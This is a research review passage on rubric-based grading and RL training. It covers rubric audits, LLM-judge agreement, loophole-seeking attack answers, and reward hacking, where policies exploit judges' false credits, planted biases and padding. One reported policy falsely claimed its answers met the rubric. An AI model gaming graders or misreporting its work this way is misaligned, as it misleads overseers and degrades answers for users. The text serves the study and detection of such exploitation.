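The classifier had two advantages over Opus. It used the difference between each faulty rubric and its sound original, while Opus saw one rubric at a time, and it had learned from labelled examples. Opus's test also included 60 sound rubrics, and it recognised only 18% of them as sound. If its score covers all 540 rubrics, it named about 61% of the planted faults. A new rubric has no sound original to compare it with, so diagnosing it would require norms from a large population of rubrics, as Aich and colleagues acknowledge.

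Both methods had trouble detecting ungrounded verification, where a criterion relies on the judge already knowing the answer. Opus missed all 60 cases. The fault barely changed any of the 17 measurements, so the classifier had to combine several small changes to catch most of the cases.

Average relevance to the task's goals rose when Sonnet merged criteria, even though the rubric got worse. Suppose a task has two equally important goals, and each of two criteria serves one of them. Each criterion has a relevance of 0.5, so the rubric's average is also 0.5. A single criterion that merges the two serves both goals and has a relevance of 1, although it adds no requirement and can no longer give partial credit. A rubric writer trained on this measure would therefore learn to merge criteria.

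Aich and colleagues also compared the experts' original weights with the simulated panel's votes. In 10 of the 48 rubrics that allowed the comparison, the rank correlation was negative, which they describe as weighting the criteria backwards. Chance could explain that count. The average correlation was only 0.195, and with about 15 criteria per rubric, each correlation would have a standard deviation of about 0.27 from chance alone. Even if the true correlation were 0.195 in every rubric, about 11 of the 48 would come out negative. The result shows that the experts' weights and the panel's votes have little in common, but not which of them is wrong.

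### Auditing medical rubrics

*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) applied the eight-mode version of RIFT to three medical benchmarks. The main one, HealthBench Professional, has 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria written by physicians. GPT-5.4 labelled the faults, and the researchers compared its labels with the majority vote of five automatic auditors.

| Fault | Flagged by GPT-5.4 | Flagged by the majority |
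|---|---|---|
| Misaligned or rigid | 65.4% | 55.9% |
| Subjective | 40.7% | 16.4% |
| Non-atomic | 29.6% | 11.3% |
| Ungrounded | 23.3% | 20.6% |
| Missing criteria (share of conversations) | 97.7% | 89.1% |

The auditors often disagreed about which criteria were faulty, with average kappas from 0.08 to 0.30 depending on the fault. The same models agreed much more when judging whether answers met the criteria, with kappas from 0.74 to 0.88. This is possibly because RIFT's labels are themselves vague criteria. An auditor has to decide whether a requirement is "unnecessarily strict", and a physician may have a reason for it that the model doesn't know. The high rate of missing criteria is less surprising, since these rubrics average about two criteria per conversation.

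Dixit and Hosseini then measured how listing several items in one criterion affects scores. Many of the physicians' criteria do this, with a list after "at least one of the following" or "all of the following". The researchers split each of these into separate criteria that shared the points equally, and had the same grader mark the same answers again. Suppose a criterion is worth 6 points and lists three warning signs, and an answer names one. Splitting lowers the answer's score from 6 to 2 if the criterion required at least one sign, and raises it from 0 to 2 if it required all three. A stricter grader would instead lower scores on both kinds of criteria.

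As expected, splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores in the affected conversations by 8.2 to 15.9 percentage points, and splitting the "all" criteria raised them by 18.9. Splitting an "at least one" penalty had the opposite effect because it reduces the deduction. On MentalHealthBench, where 53% of the "at least one" criteria are penalties, splitting every bundle raised most models' scores slightly.

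The ranking of six models on HealthBench Professional stayed the same. That is reassuring for a leaderboard, which averages over hundreds of conversations, but GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. Under "at least one", an answer with one warning sign and an answer with all three both get 6 points, so the criterion gives no training signal to distinguish them. After the split, they get 2 and 6. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the physician wanted. If one sign is enough, the split rewards unnecessary length. Dixit and Hosseini leave clinicians to decide whether one sign is enough.

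### Testing a rubric with judges and attackers

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) tests the combination of a rubric and a judge. The Amazon team compared general rubrics, each meant for many prompts, from their own method and five others. Most of the other methods derive criteria from people's choices between pairs of answers.

Three of the tests measure how reliable scores are across different judges, repeated runs of one judge, and paraphrases of the criteria. Another test checks for loopholes by having a model read a criterion and write an answer designed to score well while defeating the criterion's purpose. The judge scores this answer from 0 to 10. If it gets at least 7, a separate model that doesn't see the score decides whether the answer violates the intent. For example, suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days and a fluent answer promises 60. The judge may give that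 answer a high score if the rubric only asks for a "helpful, factual and clear" answer.

The table shows three of the other methods (Inverse CAI, AgentEval and Auto-Rubric) and three versions of the team's own rubrics.

| Rubrics | Alpha, three judges | Reruns that changed the winner | Correlation across paraphrases | Successful attacks | Choices matching people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 0.558 | 37.8% | 0.544 | 51.7% | 67.5% |
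| AgentEval | 0.582 | 28.1% | 0.702 | 33.0% | 68.2% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.319 | 13.9% | 0.365 | 29.7% | 68.7% |
| PReMISE, original | 0.531 | 26.3% | 0.597 | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, edited against attacks | 0.519 | 27.4% | 0.609 | 36.0% | 64.9% |
| PReMISE, selected by preferences | 0.499 | 24.1% | 0.548 | 43.2% | 68.6% |

No method did best on every test. Inverse CAI had the second-highest agreement between judges but the highest rate of successful attacks. Auto-Rubric had the lowest agreement but was the most consistent on reruns and the hardest to exploit. This may be partly because its criteria are so specific that they rarely apply, which gives an attacker little to exploit. On one of the four datasets, they applied to only 3% of prompts.

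A language model can edit criteria to close loopholes, using examples of answers that the judge wrongly accepted. It can add a condition for when the criterion applies, a list of things not to reward, or a cap on the score if something essential is missing. Roy and colleagues keep an edit only if it reduces successful attacks without lowering agreement between judges by more than a set amount. The edits cut the rate of successful attacks from 46.4% to 36.0%. Three human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the violations that the checking model flagged, so the true rates may be closer to 34% and 26%, plus any violations the model missed. The edited rubrics matched people's choices on ordinary pairs of answers no better than the original rubrics did.

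Another repair did bring the judges closer to people. The researchers kept only criteria on which the answers people preferred usually scored higher. The judges then matched people's choices 68.6% of the time, up from 65.0%. Agreement between judges (alpha) fell from 0.531 to 0.499, so a developer who measured only that agreement would have rejected the repair.

### Dropping criteria that divide the judges

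Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, discard criteria on which judges often split. Requiring complete unanimity would discard too much. If each of K judges independently makes an error with probability e, the chance that they agree on all M sample answers is

((1 − e)ᴷ + eᴷ)ᴹ

If three judges each apply a criterion to ten answers and independently make errors 5% of the time, they have about a 21% chance of agreeing on every answer. A rule that requires full agreement would therefore throw out about four in five criteria, even if all were perfectly clear.

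Chen, Sun and colleagues instead give each criterion a measurability score:

measurability = (1 + number of answers with a unanimous verdict) ÷ (2 + number of answers)

A criterion with unanimous verdicts on eight of ten answers scores 9/12, or 0.75. The strictest setting requires 0.80, so it would drop this criterion but keep one with nine unanimous verdicts. This is less strict than requiring unanimity on all ten answers, but it would still drop about 43% of perfectly clear criteria if judges err 5% of the time. The method needs at least three judges to give a useful signal, but no human labels.

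On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with expert labels, kappa between the judges' majority verdict and the human labels rose from 0.604 without filtering to 0.743 at the strictest setting. On two sets of financial criteria, it rose from 0.85 to 0.97 and from 0.88 to 0.97, but the reference labels there came from language models. Filtering kept only 286 of 624 criteria in one financial set and 81 of 195 in the other. The researchers give no such count for the legal criteria.

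The two kappas describe different sets of criteria, and the second set leaves out many of the hard ones, so the gain doesn't mean that the judges got better at applying any criterion. On the legal criteria, measurability also correlated only weakly (0.127) with how closely the judges matched people. The judges were more lenient, giving a verdict of "met" 55.6% to 62.9% of the time, compared with 47.1% for people, and filtering by agreement can't remove leniency that all the judges share.

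### Rewriting disputed criteria

Han and Kim kept the disputed criteria and rewrote them. Their October 2026 experiment tested whether resolving disagreements between judges also brings the judges' decisions closer to people's judgments. They fixed their hypotheses, measures and statistical tests before the evaluation began, but recorded them in their own version-control system rather than an outside registry, which is a weaker safeguard than public preregistration.

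The study used three datasets that already had human labels. SummEval supplied 400 news summaries, which three experts had scored from 1 to 5 on four qualities. HealthBench supplied 1,000 cases labelled by physicians, and USR supplied 360 chatbot replies that annotators had scored on six qualities. The five judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

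The procedure had four steps:

1. Claude Opus 5.5 split each SummEval and USR rubric into short clauses. HealthBench's 34 criteria stayed as they were.
2. The judges applied every clause to a fifth of the material, and the researchers counted how often each pair of judges disagreed.
3. They selected up to five of the most disputed clauses for each quality, but never more than half.
4. Opus rewrote each selected clause once, using the cases that had divided the judges and the judges' reasons. Where the judges had been unanimous on some cases, it could also add examples of a pass and a fail.

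The control was the most useful part of the design. Adding examples to any clause can raise agreement, so in another version Opus edited the same number of clauses, 23, chosen at random from those the procedure had not selected. If these edits helped as much as edits to the disputed clauses, finding the disputed clauses would have added nothing. Neither version used human labels. The judges then scored the remaining four fifths of the material, and the researchers compared the results with people's scores.

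| Dataset | Alpha between judges, compared with the original | Alpha between judges, compared with the control | Agreement with people, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

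Brackets show 95% intervals. The last column uses Kendall's tau for SummEval, macro F1 for HealthBench and a rank correlation for USR. Han and Kim decided in advance to count a gain in alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its interval was above zero, and only SummEval met that standard. The drop in agreement with physicians on HealthBench was no longer significant after they corrected for running nine tests.

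On SummEval, rewriting the disputed clauses made the judges more consistent, while rewriting other clauses did not. But the judges' agreement with the experts did not improve, and judging by the interval, a gain of more than about 0.02 is unlikely. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after the disputed clauses were edited than after random ones were, although each difference could be due to chance.

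Editing an ambiguous clause can make judges agree more with each other without making them agree more with people. Suppose a clause has two readings, 60% of judges hold the one people intended, and the editor also chooses that reading 60% of the time. Before the edit, two judges share a reading with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. Afterwards, all judges follow the editor's reading, so they always agree with each other, but they still agree with people on only 60% of such clauses. In Johnson and colleagues' study, an editor that had never seen the workshops might have defined "heavy embellishment" on a saree as any embellishment at all. Every judge would then have rejected the woven borders that participants accepted.

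The HealthBench criterion that forbids follow-up questions shows another kind of error. In Han and Kim's preliminary check, two judges passed a reply that asked which desk a clinic's directory names, although the user had just given that information. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "true", the passing verdict, and commented that meeting the criterion meant failing the requirement. GPT-6 Luna gave no explanation.

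A search for disagreement can miss such an error, because judges who all make it agree with one another. If only two of five judges made it, six of the ten pairs would disagree and the criterion would stand out. In the main experiment, the procedure did not select this criterion as one of its five on HealthBench, so Opus never rewrote it.

Three of the experiment's five judges are Claude models. The editor is too, and it may favour wording that Claude models interpret alike. All the material is in English, and each clause had only one rewrite. HealthBench is closer to most rubric rewards than SummEval is, but the edited criteria covered only 15% of its test cases. For overall alpha to rise by 0.05, agreement on those cases would have needed to rise by about 0.33. None of the five edits included examples. The HealthBench result is therefore weak evidence that rewriting doesn't work there.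 Physicians also disagree with each other on HealthBench, which limits how much any rewrite could help.

### Why dropping can help where rewriting did not

Dropping a disputed criterion doesn't require anyone to decide which interpretation is right. Suppose a rubric has seven clear criteria, on which judges agree with people 95% of the time, and three disputed ones, on which they agree with people 60% of the time. The average is 84.5%. Rewriting the disputed criteria without human help can make the judges agree with each other without changing that average. Dropping them raises it to 95%, because judges already agreed with people that often on the remaining seven.

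The two results don't contradict each other, because Chen, Sun and colleagues measured agreement on the criteria they kept, while Han and Kim measured agreement with people's scores for the whole answer or case. The studies also used different tasks, so they can't show that dropping criteria is the better repair.

The fever example shows the drawback of dropping criteria. The judges split on whether "see a doctor if things get worse" meets the criterion on urgent care. They are unanimous on only three of the four answers, which gives that criterion a measurability of 4/6, or 0.67. The strictest setting would remove it, leaving only the dose (3 points) and plain language (2 points).

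| Answer | What it contains | Reward after dropping | GRPO signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Vague advice on urgent care, dose, plain language | 1.0 | +0.96 |
| B | Clear urgent signs, plain language | 0.4 | −1.35 |
| C | Dose, plain language | 1.0 | +0.96 |
| D | Dose | 0.6 | −0.58 |

Every remaining verdict is correct, yet training now penalizes B most, the only answer that clearly tells the parent when to get urgent care. A disputed criterion with a small weight may be safe to drop, but a person needs to decide what to do with one that covers the main purpose of the answer. Han and Kim recommend basing that decision on a few human labels or the original instructions.

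### Why judges agree with one another more than with people

If judges made only independent errors, agreement between them would be good evidence that they measure what people measure. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested this on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five LLM judges scored each answer, and the researchers calculated the average correlation for pairs of judges, pairs of people, and pairs of one judge and one person.

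These three figures allow a further calculation. If judges and people measured the same quality with independent errors, the correlation between a judge and a person would be about

√(correlation between judges × correlation between people)

| What the raters scored | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person | Expected for judge and person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer does the task | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
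| Whether the language is acceptable | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Whether it contains hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Mukherjee and colleagues class the first quality as verifiable and the other two as subjective. On the subjective qualities, judges agreed with each other about as well as people did, but agreement between a judge and a person was only 58% to 66% of the agreement between two people. Independent errors can't explain a gap that large, so the judges must have shared something that people did not. This is the shared error in the earlier model of a judge's score. The gap was much smaller on the verifiable quality.

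Averaging more judges' scores improved agreement with people, but only up to a limit. For language, one judge's scores correlated at about 0.25 with the average of two people, and the average of five judges reached about 0.38. (These correlations are converted from the angles that Mukherjee and colleagues report.) The researchers project a limit of about 0.40 for any number of similar judges, while a single person reached 0.43. For hallucinations, the projected limit was 0.43 and a single person reached 0.44. For doing the task, two judges were enough to match one person.

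Mukherjee and colleagues expected judges to converge because developers train them on overlapping text and towards similar goals, but they did not test this explanation. In a second set of questions, on medicine, the most similar pairs of judges came from different companies, so the similarity is not limited to models from one developer. The gap also varied by language, from 0.227 in Bengali to almost zero in Telugu.

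*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) reports that judges write sophisticated critiques but base their scores on surface features, which may be what the judges have in common. Adding expert knowledge to the rubrics raised agreement by 22% in education and 27% in academic work, but lowered it in more subjective fields. Song and colleagues attribute the fall to real differences of opinion that the generic rubrics had hidden. If so, a better rubric can sometimes lower agreement between judges, as happened when Roy and colleagues selected criteria by people's preferences.

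### Repairs that use outside evidence

Information from people can correct an error that judges share, which adding more judges would only repeat. On the medical questions, Mukherjee and colleagues gave a fine-tuned judge with 24 billion parameters some human-rated examples while it scored answers. Its scores had a correlation of 0.18 with people's, compared with 0.12 for GPT-5.5. That is still very low, and they tried this with only one family of models. Fine-tuning without such examples mostly made judges use more of the scale and did not bring their rankings much closer to people's.

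Tasks with known results allow a stricter test of a rubric. *RubricCraft* (2026) describes a method that builds and repairs rubrics for spreadsheet tasks by finding where attempted solutions differ, rather than where judges differ, and checking the results against the benchmark's correct values. Its rubrics passed 29.5% of wrong spreadsheets, while a simple rubric from the same model passed 42.6%. They also failed a smaller share of nearly complete work (2.4% compared with 6.6%), so greater strictness alone doesn't explain the improvement.

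Most of that gain came from how the method builds rubrics. Repair contributed more when the attempts came from three different families of models, which exposed problems on 20 tasks that a single attempt had missed. Some of these problems were in the reference answers. When all three families agreed on a result that differed from the reference, *RubricCraft* rechecked the reference before penalising the solutions. In an audit of 19 such tasks, the reference was judged wrong in 11.

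## What happens to criteria when a model is trained on them

Before training, a developer can test a rubric only on answers that already exist. Training then changes the answers, because features that the judge rewards become more common, including those it rewards by mistake.

Suppose a criterion asks whether an answer names a sign that calls for urgent care, and the judge accepts "see a doctor if things get worse" as such a sign. Of 100 answers from the untrained policy, 40 name a real sign, 5 contain only the vague sentence and 55 contain neither. The judge disagrees with a careful physician on 5 answers, and kappa is 0.90. But the vague sentence earns as many points as a real sign and fits almost any question about an illness, so the policy can learn it quickly. After training, 45 answers might name a real sign, 50 contain only the vague sentence and 5 contain neither. The judge applies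 the criterion exactly as before, but it now disagrees with the physician on 50 answers, and kappa falls to 0.08.

### How one false credit can dominate a group

GRPO can magnify such errors because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose n answers to a prompt all deserve the reward r, and the judge falsely credits one of them with a criterion worth a share d of the total weight. That answer gets r + d, and the group's average becomes r + d/n. The credited answer is d(n − 1)/n above the average, and each of the others is d/n below it. Averaging the squares of these distances gives

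variance = [d²(n − 1)² ÷ n² + (n − 1)d² ÷ n²] ÷ n = d²(n − 1) ÷ n²

The standard deviation is the square root of this, d√(n − 1) ÷ n, so the credited answer's signal is

[d(n − 1) ÷ n] ÷ [d√(n − 1) ÷ n] = √(n − 1)

Each of the other answers gets −1/√(n − 1). With eight answers, the one with the false credit gets √7, or about 2.65, and the others get −0.38. With 16 answers, the signals are 3.87 and −0.26. Because the share d cancels, a false credit for plain language (2 of 10 points) gives the policy the same training signal as one for urgent signs (5 points). No answer in a group of n can get a larger signal than √(n − 1). Some implementations divide by n − 1 when they calculate the variance, which lowers 2.65 to 2.47, but d still cancels.

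If eight answers all miss a point and the judge wrongly credits 10.4% of missing points, as in Zhu's study, there is a 39% chance that it credits exactly one of them. This error matters less when other criteria separate the answers. If the answers' rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2, a false credit worth 0.05 raises the credited answer's training signal by only about 0.2. How often all the answers in a group get the same reward depends on how the criteria are turned into a reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which compares ways of doing this with medical criteria, reports that this happened in about two thirds of groups when the whole rubric counted as one all-or-nothing item.

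Random false credits push the policy in different directions and partly cancel over many prompts, but false credits triggered by a particular phrase or habit all push it in the same direction.

### The exploitation rate

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured how much of this happens in real training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, with rubrics from RubricHub, a collection written by language models. For each subject they did two runs with the same settings and 16 answers per prompt, one judged by GPT-4o-mini and the other by GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same answers, but its verdicts were not used in the reward.

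On the untrained model's answers, most of GPT-4o-mini's errors were false credits, where it marked a criterion as met when it wasn't. These made up 10.3% of all its medical verdicts and 19.8% of all its science verdicts. The panel's scores suggest that the answers met about 25% of the medical criteria and 30% of the science criteria. If so, GPT-4o-mini gave credit for roughly 14% of the medical criteria and 28% of the science criteria that the answers failed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, also concludes that rubric judges err mostly by wrongly accepting.

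Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge accepts it at this checkpoint but did not at the previous one. Mahmoud and colleagues count the credit as incorrect if all three panel judges reject it:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects) ÷ (weight of all newly credited criteria)

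| Training run | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The judge agreed with the panel on 83% of ordinary verdicts, but by the panel's standard it was wrong about most of what the policy had recently learned to get credit for. Two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in medicine. Each configuration had only one training run.

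The share of new credits that are false can rise even if false credits appear no faster. If an early window has 60 genuine credits and 40 false ones, and a late window has 20 genuine and 40 false, the share rises from 40% to 67% only because real improvement has slowed. But other measurements show that the policy also got worse. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. On HealthBench, the same policy peaked at 0.293 and ended at 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. (The paper's text gives a quarter, but the scores in its table give 19%.) The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B ended at 0.316 on HealthBench.

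The panel is a weaker reference for GPT-OSS-120B than for GPT-4o-mini because its members are not clearly more accurate than GPT-OSS-120B. Against medical and science experts' labels, the panel's members had macro F1 scores of 79.4 to 81.3, compared with 80.2 and 80.1 for GPT-OSS-120B and 76.3 and 74.5 for GPT-4o-mini. Some of the 15–28% of credits that the panel rejected may therefore have been correct. However, the panel rejected a credit only when all three judges did, so it missed errors that only two of them noticed.

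Running three extra judges at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a warning sign that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, sampled ten answers per prompt, and compared the probability the policy gave those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to answer as if it had been given the rubric. This measure tracked the panel's score closely in all four runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and its best value came within 100 steps of the panel's. GPT-4o-mini's score was still at or near its highest value when training ended, so it gave no signal to stop earlier.

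### Three kinds of false credit

Across the four runs, the researchers collected 53,447 credits that the whole panel had rejected. For each one, GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence explaining why the judge had been wrong, and a smaller model sorted these explanations into categories. The table gives an example of each category from the fever question and a possible change of wording.

| Error | Share | Example | Possible change |
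|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion accepted | 36.0% | The criterion requires a warning sign and where to take the child, and the answer gives only the sign | Split the criterion |
| Unstated content credited | 34.6% | The criterion requires the answer to explain that the dose depends on weight, and the answer refers to the label | Require a sentence the judge can quote |
| Loose matching | 29.4% | The criterion requires difficulty breathing, and the answer mentions "serious symptoms" | Name the fact and the near misses that don't count |

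None of these changes has been tested directly for whether it reduces false credits during training. Reminding judges that every part of a compound criterion is necessary is unlikely to be enough, because their instructions already included this reminder. Splitting compound criteria prevents this error, but it can reward fragments that are useless on their own, which is the objection to literal atomicity.

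Requiring judges to quote supporting text has some support from scoring experiments, including Hong and colleagues' work on essays. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that increasingly stated in its answers that they satisfied the rubric, even when the required derivation was missing. The researchers regraded such answers with a judge that had to ignore these statements and quote supporting text. Regrading can expose the problem afterwards, but a policy trained on the stricter judge's scores might learn to write quotable sentences with little reasoning to support them.

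The natural remedy for loose matching is to put the required fact into the criterion, as Zhang, Feng and colleagues do. They also trained with rewritten prompts, so the gain can't be credited to the criterion's wording.

The mix of errors barely changed between judges, subjects or stages of training, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors are basic to rubric judging. The labelling method may also have contributed to this consistency. It required GPT-5.4 to describe the logical structure of each error but not its subject matter, so a category such as "the judge didn't know the medicine" was unlikely to appear.

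### When the verdicts are right and the answers get worse

A more accurate judge did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B and had the panel compare its answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. (The paper's table of counts, which leaves out ties, gives 86.3% and 82.2%.)

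Judges scoring without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The overall score fell from 4.91 to 3.89, and the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The rubrics help explain the growth. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting style. Only 8.6% was for criteria that checked whether statements were true or something was absent. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

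The policy can't see the rubric when it answers, so it has to guess which points will earn credit. If wrong guesses aren't penalised, adding a sentence can raise the score but not lower it. In the same paper, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when its instructions included the medical criteria, about twice the highest score the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini reached without them. The untrained model could already write most of what the rubrics required, but it needed to be told which points they listed.

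Longer answers also contain more errors, even if each claim is as reliable as before. If 10% of claims are false, an answer with 20 claims has two errors and one with 60 has six. In the data, as answers to a prompt met more presence criteria, the number of incorrect claims rose (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect did not (−0.01).

### Whether judges without a rubric can be trusted

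Judges without a rubric have biases too, and in this experiment their instructions favoured short answers. Conciseness was one of the five qualities they scored. For factual correctness, an answer got 5 points if it had one or two errors and 1 point if it had five or more, so the 20-claim answer above would score 5 and the 60-claim answer 1, despite the same error rate. The instructions also said that a long list with several mistakes should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer, though someone who wants a thorough reference might disagree. No people compared the answers, so the 78.4% figure measures the preferences of three models under these instructions.

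In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges working without a rubric disagreed about whether a model answered better before or after training on science rubrics. One preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs, and the other preferred it in 90.3%. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model, in 65.7% and 93.6% of pairs respectively.

The same study has better evidence that the medical decline is real. It comes from training Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts and scoring the answers on HealthBench in two ways. The coverage score uses the detailed criteria for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. The appropriateness score uses criteria that physicians had agreed on and that the policy never trained on.

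| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric: rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

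In one test conversation, the user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The policy trained on the weighted sum replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the reply not bury the referral in verbose text. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied these criteria, so the results are still subject to some judge bias. But physicians chose what to check, so the decline doesn't merely reflect a model's preferences.

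The researchers attribute the loss in appropriateness to scoring by weighted sum. A correct decision about urgent care and a reminder to drink water may earn the same points, and the reminder is much easier to write. In the all-or-nothing version, an answer earns the points for a group of related criteria only if it meets all of them, so meeting an easy criterion can't make up for missing a hard one in the same group. This change recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, with the wording of the criteria unchanged.

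Even the best version stayed 17 points below the untrained model, so changing how the verdicts are combined only partly fixes the problem. The study also doesn't rule out length as a cause. Answers from the model trained on the weighted sum were about four times as long as the untrained model's, so a 42% cut still left them more than twice as long.

Before training, a developer can test whether a rubric rewards the wrong changes by editing sample answers and comparing the rewards. In 300 clinical cases, naming an item without analysing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A rubric with this problem will reward the wrong changes even if judges apply it consistently.

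### Planting a bias and trying to detect it

In ordinary training, it is hard to tell when a policy starts exploiting its judge, because nobody knows the correct reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding known biases to the reward. In their test bed, CHERRL, one judge scores the answer against the rubric and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature. The features were certain words, a warm tone, a fixed layout and self-praise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on an instruction-following dataset and a health dataset.

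The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. The timing depended on whether the feature already appeared in good answers. Exploitation began by step 116 for three features that were about equally common in good and poor answers, but took more than 450 steps for two that were much less common in good answers. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that a judge's bias is most dangerous when it favours something good answers often have, such as detail or a confident tone. Such a bias would also be hard to recognise as an error in a check before training.

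Training with a planted bias could make the model much worse. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. In the two settings where the policy did not exploit the bias, the researchers suspect that the rewarded feature was too rare for the policy to find in time, so it might still have found the feature with longer training.

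Wang and colleagues then tested whether an automatic agent could use training logs to find when the exploitation began. The agent had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compared early and late answers, looked for a habit that had spread, and narrowed down when the spread began. The best version detected all six cases, and its estimates differed from the reference step by 20 steps on average and 82 at most. General coding agents also detected all six but were less precise, and simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three.

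All six runs contained exploitation, so these scores don't measure false alarms. Each run also had a single planted habit that was visible in the text. A gradual loss of accuracy, or several biases at once, may be harder to find.

### Negative criteria and a penalty for padding

If a rubric mostly rewards answers for what they include, developers can add criteria that penalise faults. But they have to specify each fault in advance, and a policy can produce faults they didn't anticipate. If the criteria are combined in a weighted sum, an answer can also offset a penalty by meeting more of the other criteria.

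ProRubric avoids this with failure clauses. An answer that delays urgent care, for example, loses all the points for that group of criteria. Without the clauses, the appropriateness score was 34.5 instead of 36.8, but scores varied by up to 2.7 points between training runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, penalise padding without listing every form it can take. Their reward, FORK, treats the usual rubric score as recall, the share of the required content that an answer covers. It adds precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct. To decide what is necessary, a judge matches sentences to criteria. Each criterion has one unit of credit to divide among the sentences that address it, so three sentences about the same warning sign get a third each. Sentences with too little credit count as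 unnecessary. With equal emphasis on both parts, the reward is

reward = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A short answer to the fever question scores 0.8 if its precision and recall are both 0.8. A long answer that covers everything but has a precision of 0.25 scores 0.4, although its ordinary rubric score would be 1.0.

Ryu and colleagues compared FORK with the ordinary reward, using the same base model and rubric collection as Mahmoud and colleagues. With FORK, coverage was similar and answers were 2.6 times shorter. The model trained with FORK beat the untrained model in 68.0% of medical comparisons, against 10.6% for the model trained with the ordinary reward. FORK also reached higher precision than either adding two generic criteria, one for necessity and one for factual correctness, or giving existing negative criteria more weight.

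The win rates come from GPT-5.4, given the same instructions that favoured short, error-free answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison. However, Ryu and colleagues report that the preference for FORK persisted under other instructions. A harder problem is that judges found necessity difficult to assess, and their verdicts agreed only moderately with those of stronger models. FORK also makes omissions in the rubric more harmful. If the fever rubric doesn't mention fluids, a useful sentence about fluids adds nothing to the ordinary reward, but FORK counts it as padding and lowers the score.

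### Updating the rubric during training

A developer can revise the rubric as the policy changes instead of predicting every fault. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a method that rewrites criteria and adjusts their weights during training. In its HealthBench run, the method changed 45.2% of the criteria and raised the score on HealthBench-Hard from 8.83 to 13.02. A new policy trained on the final rubric from the start scored only 9.04, recovering 5% of that gain. On a dental imaging test, the final rubric recovered 20.7% of the gain.

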